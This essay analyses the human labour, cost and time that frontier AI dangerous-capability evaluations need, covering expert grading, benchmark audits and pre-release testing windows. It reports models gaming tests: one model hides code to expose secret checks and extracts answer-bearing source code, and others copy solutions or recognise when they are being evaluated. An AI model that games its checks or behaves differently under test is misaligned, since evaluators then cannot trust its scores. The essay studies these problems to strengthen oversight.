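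The platforms' own figures suggest that assessors need little expert time compared with what the platforms supply. At Mercor's average rate of $90 an hour, $4 million a day buys about 44,000 hours of work, and the example assessment needs 1,200. One hundred such assessments a year worldwide would take 120,000 hours, which is less than three days of Mercor's business or about 67 people working full-time. Mercor is also only one supplier. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, put its rival Handshake's annualised gross revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million.

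The supply of experts has also grown as companies spent more. Mercor took on 30,000 people in 2025, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, now says its network includes over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists. The company grew by paying people who already had the skills enough to take on extra work, which suggests that assessors could do the same in fields where the answers are not hazardous.

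Foody says there is a shortage, with AI companies demanding three to four times what Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. He has an interest in saying so because he sells what is in short supply, and pay does not clearly support his claim. A shortage on that scale should push rates up, yet Mercor's published average has been $111 an hour on one page and, more recently, $90 on another, though the two may not count the same contracts. AITraining.jobs also shows no premium for red-teaming, which has the same $90 median as mathematics and science work.

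Companies also pay for tests whose answers are hard to mark. Mercor and the legal AI company Harvey have built a test of 1,749 attorney-written legal tasks that scores finished work such as memos. Another test, made with Google, requires engineering documents that a licensed reviewer would sign off. Mercor advertises similar partnerships in accounting, software and banking. Long professional tasks are therefore affordable when somebody expects to sell a product to the profession.

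Dangerous-capability tests are short of ordinary expertise mainly because companies spend the money on training instead. Training on marked answers makes a model more valuable, while using them in a dangerous-capability test brings in no revenue. If the test reveals a danger, the developer may have to delay the release or pay for safeguards. In 2024 Apollo Research wrote that there was little incentive to pay for such tests or build them, because most of the work rested on voluntary commitments. It also warned that developers might criticise a test or question its legitimacy when the result threatened to cost them money.

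Third-party evaluators don't have training budgets, so grading costs are a bigger burden for them. METR planned its 2024 protocol around a total of a few million dollars, and grading alone would use $1.8 million of that for ten models at $180,000 each. An evaluator could ask the developer to pay, as long as the developer had no say in who graded the answers.

More money would help less with grading the most dangerous material, at least in the short term. To do the 1,200 hours of grading in two weeks, an assessor would need 15 full-time graders with the right speciality, permission to read the answers and no stake in the result. The assessor would have to find and vet them before the model was ready, which is the main argument for standing panels of graders.

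## How much human labour does automatic grading still need?

Automatic grading removes the need for people to mark answers, but they still do nearly all the other work. They write the tasks, build the computer environments the model works in, check the answer keys, and time other people on the same tasks so that assessors can interpret the score. After the run, someone also has to check how the model achieved its passes. Apollo Research wrote that a single good suite can take a small research team several months of full-time work. Four people working 150 hours a month for four months would put in 2,400 hours, twice the time needed to grade one model in the earlier example of expert-judged long tasks.

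### Finding tasks that a program can check

Software grades FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, but expert mathematicians wrote and vetted every problem. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the software compares that answer with the key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days.

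Epoch also runs a set of unsolved research problems, which working mathematicians propose and an editorial board screens for importance. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the board accepts a problem only if a computer can verify a solution, so that nobody has to read a proof each time a model offers one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the pilot set leans towards combinatorics and number theory because Epoch found the most problems of this kind there. The set therefore shows gradability bias even though mathematics has plenty of willing experts.

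Other test builders save labour by reusing existing problems. SWE-bench, a coding test from 2023, takes reported faults from public software projects and checks a model's repair with the tests that accompanied the original repair. Many of these tasks turned out to be vague or unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, after about 5,100 reviews, or roughly ten for each task kept.

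A finished suite also needs upkeep. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, on a suite of tasks. In January 2026 the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, as METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53 (METR, 2026). METR therefore revised or removed two in five of the original tasks in less than a year, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

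### Timing people on the same tasks

A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks are for people. METR measures difficulty by paying skilled professionals to attempt a task under the same conditions as the model, then averaging the times of those who succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used more than 800 of these attempts, known as baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. Nearly all of that time went into 558 attempts at the longer tasks, because the other tasks take only seconds. Only 286 of the 558 succeeded, so almost half produced no usable completion time.

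Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, reports that 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks for $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for fast and successful work. If those rates applied throughout, the 2,529 hours would have cost between $126,000 and $253,000 before bonuses. METR used the human times to estimate horizons for 33 models, so this comes to between $3,800 and $7,700 a model, compared with $180,000 for expert grading of a single model in the earlier example.

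The saving is harder to repeat as tasks get longer. METR's January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, down from 6. It estimated the rest. To time those 26 properly, METR might want three successful attempts at each. If half of all attempts failed, and failed attempts also took eight hours, this would take at least 1,248 hours, about as long as the expert grading that automatic scoring is supposed to avoid. On the same assumptions, one task that takes a month, or 167 working hours, would need about 1,000 hours.

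Measured times can also mislead. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software faults as the people who maintain the software. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that its human times are probably too long.

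Witkin also objects that METR recruited mainly through its employees' contacts and that hourly pay rewards slow work. He concludes that nobody can draw anything meaningful from the results. That goes too far, since an error that stretched every task by the same factor would leave the rate of progress unchanged, although Witkin argues that short and long tasks are affected differently. A release decision depends more on a model's measured capability than on the rate of progress. Human times that are too long make a model look more capable than it is, which is less dangerous than making it look less capable.

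### Auditing the answer keys

A faulty answer key can go unnoticed for years when nobody reads the responses. In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch published audits of three widely used tests. None specifically tests dangerous capability, but OpenAI uses coding results to track progress under its Preparedness Framework.

| Test | How the auditors found faults | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that a model often failed | 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of all 500 |
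| SWE-bench Pro | An automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks, then AI agents and five engineers per task examined them | 27.4% by the agents' review, 34.1% by the engineers', about 30% overall |
| FrontierMath | An AI-assisted review flagged problems, and people then checked them | 42% |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) focused on tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% figure does not describe the whole benchmark. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a check that required details the task never mentioned. In one case, the checking code looked for a function called "get_annotation" and rejected correct repairs that used any other name. In another 18.8%, the checks covered features that the task description left out.

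If none of the faulty tasks could be passed honestly, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and an assessor could easily have mistaken the slowdown for a limit in the models' ability.

OpenAI also found the opposite error. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had thought almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which named the parameter the checks required. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for certain tasks, which means the models had been trained on some of the material. Epoch AI labels the test "Flawed", and its *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 tasks that work on Epoch's own systems.

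OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers made at least 1,430 reviews and judged 249 tasks broken, while the agent-assisted review found 200. The two differed most on checks that let an incomplete repair pass, which engineers marked as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the first filter had cleared, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company had found some models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

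Even answer keys written by experts can contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By 12 June, after human checks, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Tier 4, the hardest, lost 7 of its 50 problems and needed corrections to 12 more.

OpenAI points out that AI is making these audits cheaper. Three engineers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified before six others looked again, so the faults may not be due to too little human attention. Unlike the first group, the second had a record of strong models repeatedly failing the same tasks. An assessor can't obtain that record until models are good enough to make the failures suspicious, so some of the checking has to wait until the test is in use.

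### Deciding whether a pass counts

Even when the tasks and answer keys are sound, someone has to decide whether the model passed in an acceptable way. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much can depend on that decision.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret checks, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

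| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The three figures come from the same runs. METR fits a curve in which the chance that a model completes a task is

p = σ((log h − log t) × β)

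where t is the task's human time, h is the model's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms and β = 1, this simplifies to h / (h + t). A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would then complete a 30-hour task 27% of the time, and one with a horizon of 270 hours would complete it 90% of the time. Only a few tasks in the suite are that long, so a decision about cheating on a handful of them can move the whole curve. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data at all on several of the most informative long tasks.

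None of the three treatments is neutral. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the work honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. The usual rule, which counts cheats as failures, is sensible for measuring ordinary skill, but it also gives the lowest figure, which suits a developer making an inability argument. The figures range from 11.3 hours to nearly seven working weeks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier.

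METR considered none of the figures robust, so its staff had to make a judgement that was meant to come from the automatic score. They used other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

Language models also do much of the routine sorting. METR runs each model it assesses about 1,000 times. Language models and keyword searches scan the runs for signs of cheating, and staff look for more. Several people then check the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. If 10% of the runs were flagged and two reviewers each spent half an hour on every flagged run, the checking would take 100 hours of labour. If 50% were flagged, it would take 500 hours.

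The amount of human checking needed probably varies a great deal between models. CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. These rates would not carry over directly to METR's tasks, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects them. Still, an assessor can't know in advance how much checking a new model will need.

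A pass earned without cheating may also mean less than it seems. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a METR test of an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic check but very rarely passed a person's review. The checks tested whether the code worked but missed much of what a maintainer would want before accepting it.

### Saturation

Broken tasks cause more trouble as scores approach 100%. If 5% of a test's tasks are broken, that hardly matters when a model scores 50%, but when it scores 95%, the broken tasks could explain every remaining failure. The assessor then has to check each failure to find out whether the model has any weakness left.

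Saturation also shortens the useful life of a task suite, so assessors get less use from the labour of building it. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. METR now calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its suite has few tasks that the newest models cannot do. In 2025, when the leading models' horizons lay between one and four hours, the suite was already short of tasks in that range. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counted only 14.

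Adding harder tasks makes estimates more precise. When METR went from 14 long tasks to 31, the upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central figure to 2.3 times. But each new task takes longer to write, check and time than the ones it replaces. In November 2026 METR published new measurements, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful,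 so assessors can't yet leave test-building to the models.

In mathematics, assessors can avoid some of this work. Epoch AI now gives models unsolved problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt at each and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A solution can be a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to know the answer beforehand. No equivalent check exists for a virus protocol. Epoch AI reports that models and people had solved 17 of the problems by late October. Each published solution may end up in the training data of later models, which would make the set less useful as a test.

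### Building once and running again

How much labour automatic grading saves depends on how many models are given the same test. Suppose an automatic suite takes 5,000 hours to build, about half for the team's work and half for human baselines on the scale of METR's. Checking for cheating takes another 100 hours per model, or 500 if the model cheats a lot. An expert-judged test with 20 long tasks might take 600 hours to build, at 30 hours for each task and its rubric, and each model would need 1,200 hours of grading, as before. The table gives the hours of human work per model, including each model's share of the building time.

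| Models tested | Automatic, little cheating | Automatic, much cheating | Expert-judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,100 | 5,500 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 1,350 | 1,750 | 1,350 |
| 10 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| 30 | 267 | 667 | 1,220 |

Once a suite exists, running it on another model takes between a twelfth and two fifths of the labour of expert grading. Over the suite's whole life, including the work of building it, the saving is smaller, and on these figures it disappears if the suite is used on fewer than four models. If a suite lasts eight months, the time SWE-bench Pro took to go from hard to nearly solved, an assessor who tests five models a year would use it on only three. A suite shared by many developers would reach thirty models much sooner.

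The building figure is the least certain of these inputs. A test harvested from public software with no human baselines costs far less, though the audits suggest that some of the saving is later spent on repairs. Expert-judged tasks can saturate too. OpenAI ended its audit of SWE-bench Verified by pointing to GDPval, a test of professional work for which specialists write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. OpenAI called this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

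For automatically graded tasks, assessors can write the tasks, measure how long people take on them and correct the answer keys months before a new model exists. Expert graders can't start until the model has produced something to grade.

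## How long do assessors get before a release?

The time between a model's first working version and its release limits how much expert judging an assessor can do. Documented testing windows for third-party evaluators since early 2025 have mostly lasted from three working days to three weeks. That is enough time to run a prepared automatic test, but usually not enough to recruit experts, have them mark long answers and write up the result.

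### Windows on record

Developers do not always publish how long outsiders had with a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists cases where a developer or evaluator gave a figure. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so figures that rest on this list alone are less certain. The list agrees with OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* on GPT-4.5 and with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also reports a window of less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

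The table shows what each window would mean for the earlier example of an expert-judged test, which needed 1,200 hours of grading. If an expert can mark carefully for six hours a day, then

graders needed = 1,200 / (6 × working days)

rounded up to a whole person. The working days are weekdays, counted from the published dates or durations. The last column of figures is hypothetical, since nothing suggests that any of these evaluators attempted grading on that scale.

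| Release | Evaluator | Window | Working days | Graders for 1,200 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 40 | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | 40 | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | 11 to 15 | 14 to 19 | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, access from four weeks before release | 15 to 20 | 10 to 14 | miclchen |
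| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | At most 5 | At least 40 | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | 20 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 | 34 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | 67 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 40 | Anthropic |
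| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days | 6 | 34 | miclchen |

Testing windows did not shrink steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, less than it had with GPT-5 a year later. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, summarising a Financial Times report from April 2025, describes a much steeper fall, from six months of testing for GPT-4 to days for o3. Those two figures may not measure the same thing. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, but miclchen found no published figure for how long each of them had access. In July 2026 some testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

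Some developers report longer windows. In a Future of Life Institute comparison of eight companies, the longest continuous access an outside evaluator had received before a release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. These are maximums, mostly from the companies' own survey answers. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, so their figures are hard to check.

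An evaluator may also be unable to use the whole window. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the developer caps how much they can send through it. If an evaluator needs 1,000 attempts, roughly the number METR makes for each model, and each takes four hours on average, a cap of 20 attempts at once means the runs will take 200 hours, or more than eight days around the clock. That is longer than METR had with GPT-4.5, and it doesn't include time for grading.

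### What fits into a week

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sorts the institute's tests into three tiers by the effort they take. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking the results and writing the report. A standard assessment adds some manual work and some expert red teaming, and takes one to two weeks. An elevated assessment includes full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift study, and can take several weeks. AISI moves up a tier only if the tier below turns up something concerning or surprising.

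Testing a model that raised concern at every stage might therefore take three days, then one to two weeks, then three more weeks, or 23 to 28 working days in total. No window in the table is that long. Only the automated tier fits into most of the windows, and its report would not have been ready within the three days AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI describes the tiers as an ideal it is still working towards, and considers it an open question how far one tier's results can substitute for the next tier's.

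The table understates the number of graders needed because it treats the whole window as grading time. If the model needs two days to produce its answers and the evaluator needs two days to combine the marks, a 20-day window leaves 16 days for grading and requires 13 experts. A six-day window leaves two days and requires 100. The cost stays the same, but all 100 experts would have to be free on the same two days, and in the earlier illustration there were only 100 trusted and independent judges for a virus-recovery protocol.

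An evaluator with little time can run a less thorough test. According to OpenAI, METR ran "quick experiments" on GPT-4.5, using supporting software it had optimised for another model, o1. OpenAI also shared some of its internal results, and METR checked whether its own were in line with them. METR considered this kind of verification a promising direction for third-party evaluators. Verification takes less time than testing from scratch, but the evaluator still depends on the developer's choice of tests.

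Anthropic fitted expert trials into its own schedule for Opus 4.6. In one trial, it split 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology into two groups, one with the model and one with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological methods, and several experts graded the reports. The group with the model scored about twice as high.

The length of Anthropic's virology trial has varied by model. Participants had two days with Claude Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6, and their protocols averaged 8.4, 5.6 and 6.6 critical failures respectively. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference in time may explain some of the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the trial can't establish whether Opus 4.6 is less dangerous or its participants needed another day.

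Building good supporting software also takes time. On one of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the standard software. An evaluator with three days will normally use whatever software is ready.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 release

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. AISI had tested an early version over three working days to see whether the model would try to sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it for that work. The test examined the model's behaviour rather than its ability in biology or cyberattack. AISI compared the model with two earlier Claude models and found no sabotage. Three days would hardly have been enough to both write and run such a test.

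AISI also found that the model mentioned being under evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for the earlier models. But when shown a test conversation and a real one and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. AISI cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

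Apollo Research received one checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training was complete, on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before the release. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its real testing window was shorter than these dates suggest. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. According to the statement Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic, its testing should not be counted as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

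Apollo's "high levels" of remarks about testing seem inconsistent with AISI's 2.3%. The organisations used different scenarios and possibly different versions of the model, which could explain the gap. Running each other's scenarios would have been a natural next step, but the release date did not leave enough time.

Apollo's refusal is useful because it lets readers see the gap in testing. A system card that mentions an outside evaluator can reassure readers even when the evaluator had too little time to learn anything. Automatic grading makes this worse because it produces a score even if the evaluator did little to bring out the model's abilities.

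CAISI, which had a week of access, came closest to an expert-judged assessment of danger. With other US government partners, it probed whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and workable ideas to biology experts in a national security context. It may not have spent the whole week probing, though. According to miclchen, CAISI spent at least two to three days on red teaming when it had a similar window for Opus 4.5.

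Anthropic also worked "under time pressure", using Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems. The company warns that this could let a misaligned model influence the tests meant to measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code they do not fully understand. It did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. A harsher commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, argues that capabilities are advancing much faster than Anthropic can maintain its formal testing procedures.

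Staff opinion was one kind of expert judgement that did fit the schedule. Opus 4.6's benchmark scores were roughly high enough that Anthropic could no longer easily use them to rule out its next threshold for AI research, the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought it could do that job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it might with powerful enough ones. A survey takes hours rather than weeks and draws on people who know the work. But these people also work for the company that wants to release the model, and they were judging their general experience of it rather than a fixed set of finished work.

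### The 20-day benchmark

Two documents from 2025 suggest a minimum of 20 business days. The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what developers who sign it must do about the most serious risks. As miclchen quotes it, the Code calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, describes the same period as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

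Both wordings allow shorter tests. The Code's signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate time, access, information and resources such as computing. According to Future of Life Institute, this duty does not apply if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer cannot find evaluators despite reasonable efforts. AEF-1 limits its figure to novel systems.

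Most of the recent windows fall far short of the 20-business-day benchmark. Every Anthropic window in the table lasted six working days or fewer, and AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 were 15% of the benchmark. METR may have had the full 20 days with GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before OpenAI released the model on 7 August, but it gave its preliminary results on 1 August, and it is unclear whether it kept access until the release. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and it notes that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its published account. Google DeepMind's range of three to five weeks runs from below the benchmark to above it, and xAI's figure exceeds it.

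A short assessment window does not necessarily breach the Code. GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 came out before the Code did. Anthropic could also argue that Opus 4.6, which followed Opus 4.5 by about ten weeks, was not substantially novel. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lightest form of external access may suit minor updates. But the same reasoning applies to the next model, and several modest updates can add up to a large gain in ability without any one of them qualifying for a full assessment. Anthropic raises a related worry about one of its automated biology tests, where gradual gains could hide the fact that a model has crossed an important threshold.

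Expert judging would be possible in 20 days, but not easy. Ten to 13 experts could finish the 1,200 hours if the evaluator had already found and vetted them. Twenty days would not be enough to run AISI's three tiers one after another. How closely evaluators can examine the model also depends on their access to it. Many can only send it questions and read its answers, and 20 days of that may reveal less than a shorter period in which they can adjust the model's training.

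### A trial that outlasted the models

The most realistic tests of biological ability take longer than any release window. The clearest case is a 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites, which found no significant effect of AI help. Researchers randomly assigned novices to work with or without AI between June and August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 between the trial's end and its publication, and Opus 4.6 in the same month as the results. The trial could not have included any of these three Claude models, so a developer could not fairly cite it in an inability argument for them.

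The trial also needed many participants to give precise results. If its two groups were equal, each had about 76 members, enough for roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% as reliably would have required about 290 people in each group, all of them with laboratory space, supervision and several weeks of free time.

The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose could still use this trial to judge later models, but a model that scored far above those in the trial would fall outside the range the trial covered. Anthropic has funded longer-term studies of laboratory skills and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up through lab work. The experts Anthropic surveyed agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated.

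### Whether windows have to be short

Developers choose their release dates, so short testing windows are partly their choice. Sources cited by The Decoder say OpenAI shortened its testing to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows and limited access both seem to result from testing being voluntary.

In 2025, OpenAI said in its defence that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Short windows push assessors towards automatic tests, and the speed of those tests then helps developers argue that short windows are enough. The same report describes a decline in more demanding work. OpenAI had given older models extra training on specialised material (fine-tuning) to see how far they could help with biological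 misuse, but it had not published such results for its newer ones.

Charnock and colleagues note that longer testing requires staff to supervise evaluators and disrupts release schedules, and that wider access brings some risk of leaks. They think a developer could limit the burden by appointing one person to deal with evaluators and by following a common standard instead of negotiating terms each time. A developer that waits alone also gives its competitors a head start, so long testing windows are easier to sustain if every company has to offer them.

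Testing earlier versions of a model would give assessors more time without delaying the release. Developers already do this in-house. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout GPT-4.5's training, and Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, including some without safeguards. Outside evaluators could also start early. In its account of METR's work on GPT-4.5, OpenAI acknowledges that third parties can give only limited assurances from tests on a fully trained model.

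Suppose a developer handed over a checkpoint eight weeks before release. Experts could spend four weeks grading its work, and evaluators could use the last week to run automatic tests on both the checkpoint and the final model. If the two scored about the same, the experts' verdict would probably apply to the final model too. If the final model scored higher, the experts could grade a fifth of the tasks again, which would take 240 hours, or eight people for five days.

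Testing early checkpoints relies on the questionable assumption that they resemble the released model. A former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints in place of the released model, while OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. AISI later confirmed that its findings on an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 also seemed to hold for the finished model. But Anthropic found that some of its snapshots did better in biology and related fields and others in cyber or autonomy tests, so it counted the highest score from any snapshot. Experts who graded only one snapshot could easily have picked a weak one. Automatic tests would detect the difference only if scores were not already near the maximum, and Anthropic's automated tests for its next biological threshold were already largely saturated.

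Early testing also helps when the danger comes from the model itself. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI's outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished only after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff, whereas xAI reported finishing its tests before internal deployment. Evaluators with continuing access inside a developer could start before a model is deployed internally or released publicly. A novice who wants help with a virus still has to wait for the public release, so the weeks before it remain the important ones for that threat.

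## Why are reproducible and comparable scores in demand?

Automatic scores are in demand partly because they are fast, but also because a program applies the same rule to every model. An outsider can therefore repeat the measurement and compare it with last year's. Assessors would still want these scores if they had longer to test.

### Who uses the scores

A developer needs to set its threshold before seeing the results. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that should take a person more than an hour, and set the threshold at an average pass rate above 50% over ten runs. The model passed 21.24 tasks on average, just below the 22.5 it had to exceed. If Anthropic had chosen the threshold afterwards, nobody outside the company could have known whether it picked 50% because of the danger or to suit the result.

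A regulator needs a result it can check without taking the developer's word. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that makers of cars and aircraft have standards for how much safety work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves when they have done enough.

Personal confidence is a poor basis for an audit because small differences in it compound. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of an inability argument for cyberattacks with seven independent components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, an assessor must be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. Confidence of 99% in each component gives only 93% overall, and 95% gives 70%. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are 95% or 99% sure of something,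 so two honest assessors could easily reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

Evaluators such as METR want to track how AI capabilities change over time. Software scored every model on METR's curve by the same rule, whereas human graders who became stricter over the years would distort the curve.

Researchers want to know whether the difference between two scores is real or due to luck, and for that they need repeated runs.

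### What repeated runs add

If a model's score varies from run to run with standard deviation s, the average of n runs has a standard error of s / √n. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

If Opus 4.6 had the same 47.2% chance of passing each of the 45 coding tasks, and the tasks were independent, the standard deviation of a single run would be √(45 × 0.472 × 0.528), or about 3.35 tasks. The table shows the interval around the reported average of 21.24 for different numbers of runs.

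| Runs | Standard error | 95% interval | Entirely below 22.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 14.7 to 27.8 | No |
| 10 | 1.06 | 19.2 to 23.3 | No |
| 30 | 0.61 | 20.0 to 22.4 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.33 | 20.6 to 21.9 | Yes |

Ten runs might therefore have been too few to establish that the model was below the bar. But assuming that the model has the same chance of passing every task overstates the noise. A real model passes some tasks almost every time and fails others almost every time, so its scores vary less between runs than that assumption implies.

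Repeating the runs corrects only for chance. OpenAI's audit found faulty checks in many of this benchmark's hardest tasks, and more runs would make the average more precise without removing the errors those checks cause.

The number of runs also affects scores when assessors report the best result instead of the average. Anthropic runs each of its AI research tests 30 times and reports the maximum for most of them. An outcome that occurs in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs and a 79% chance in thirty. One company's best score from ten runs is therefore not comparable with another's best score from thirty.

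### Less room for the convenient answer

The best argument for automatic scores is that they give assessors less room to influence the result. A developer that finds a danger in its own model may lose months of sales, and it controls most of the evidence. When it asks experts for an opinion, it can choose the experts, word the question, question some of them again and stop once the answer seems reasonable. It may do all this in good faith, and little of it leaves a trace. When software does the scoring, the developer still chooses the tasks, the threshold and the supporting software, but it can publish those choices before the run. Another organisation with the same files and access to the model can then repeat the test.

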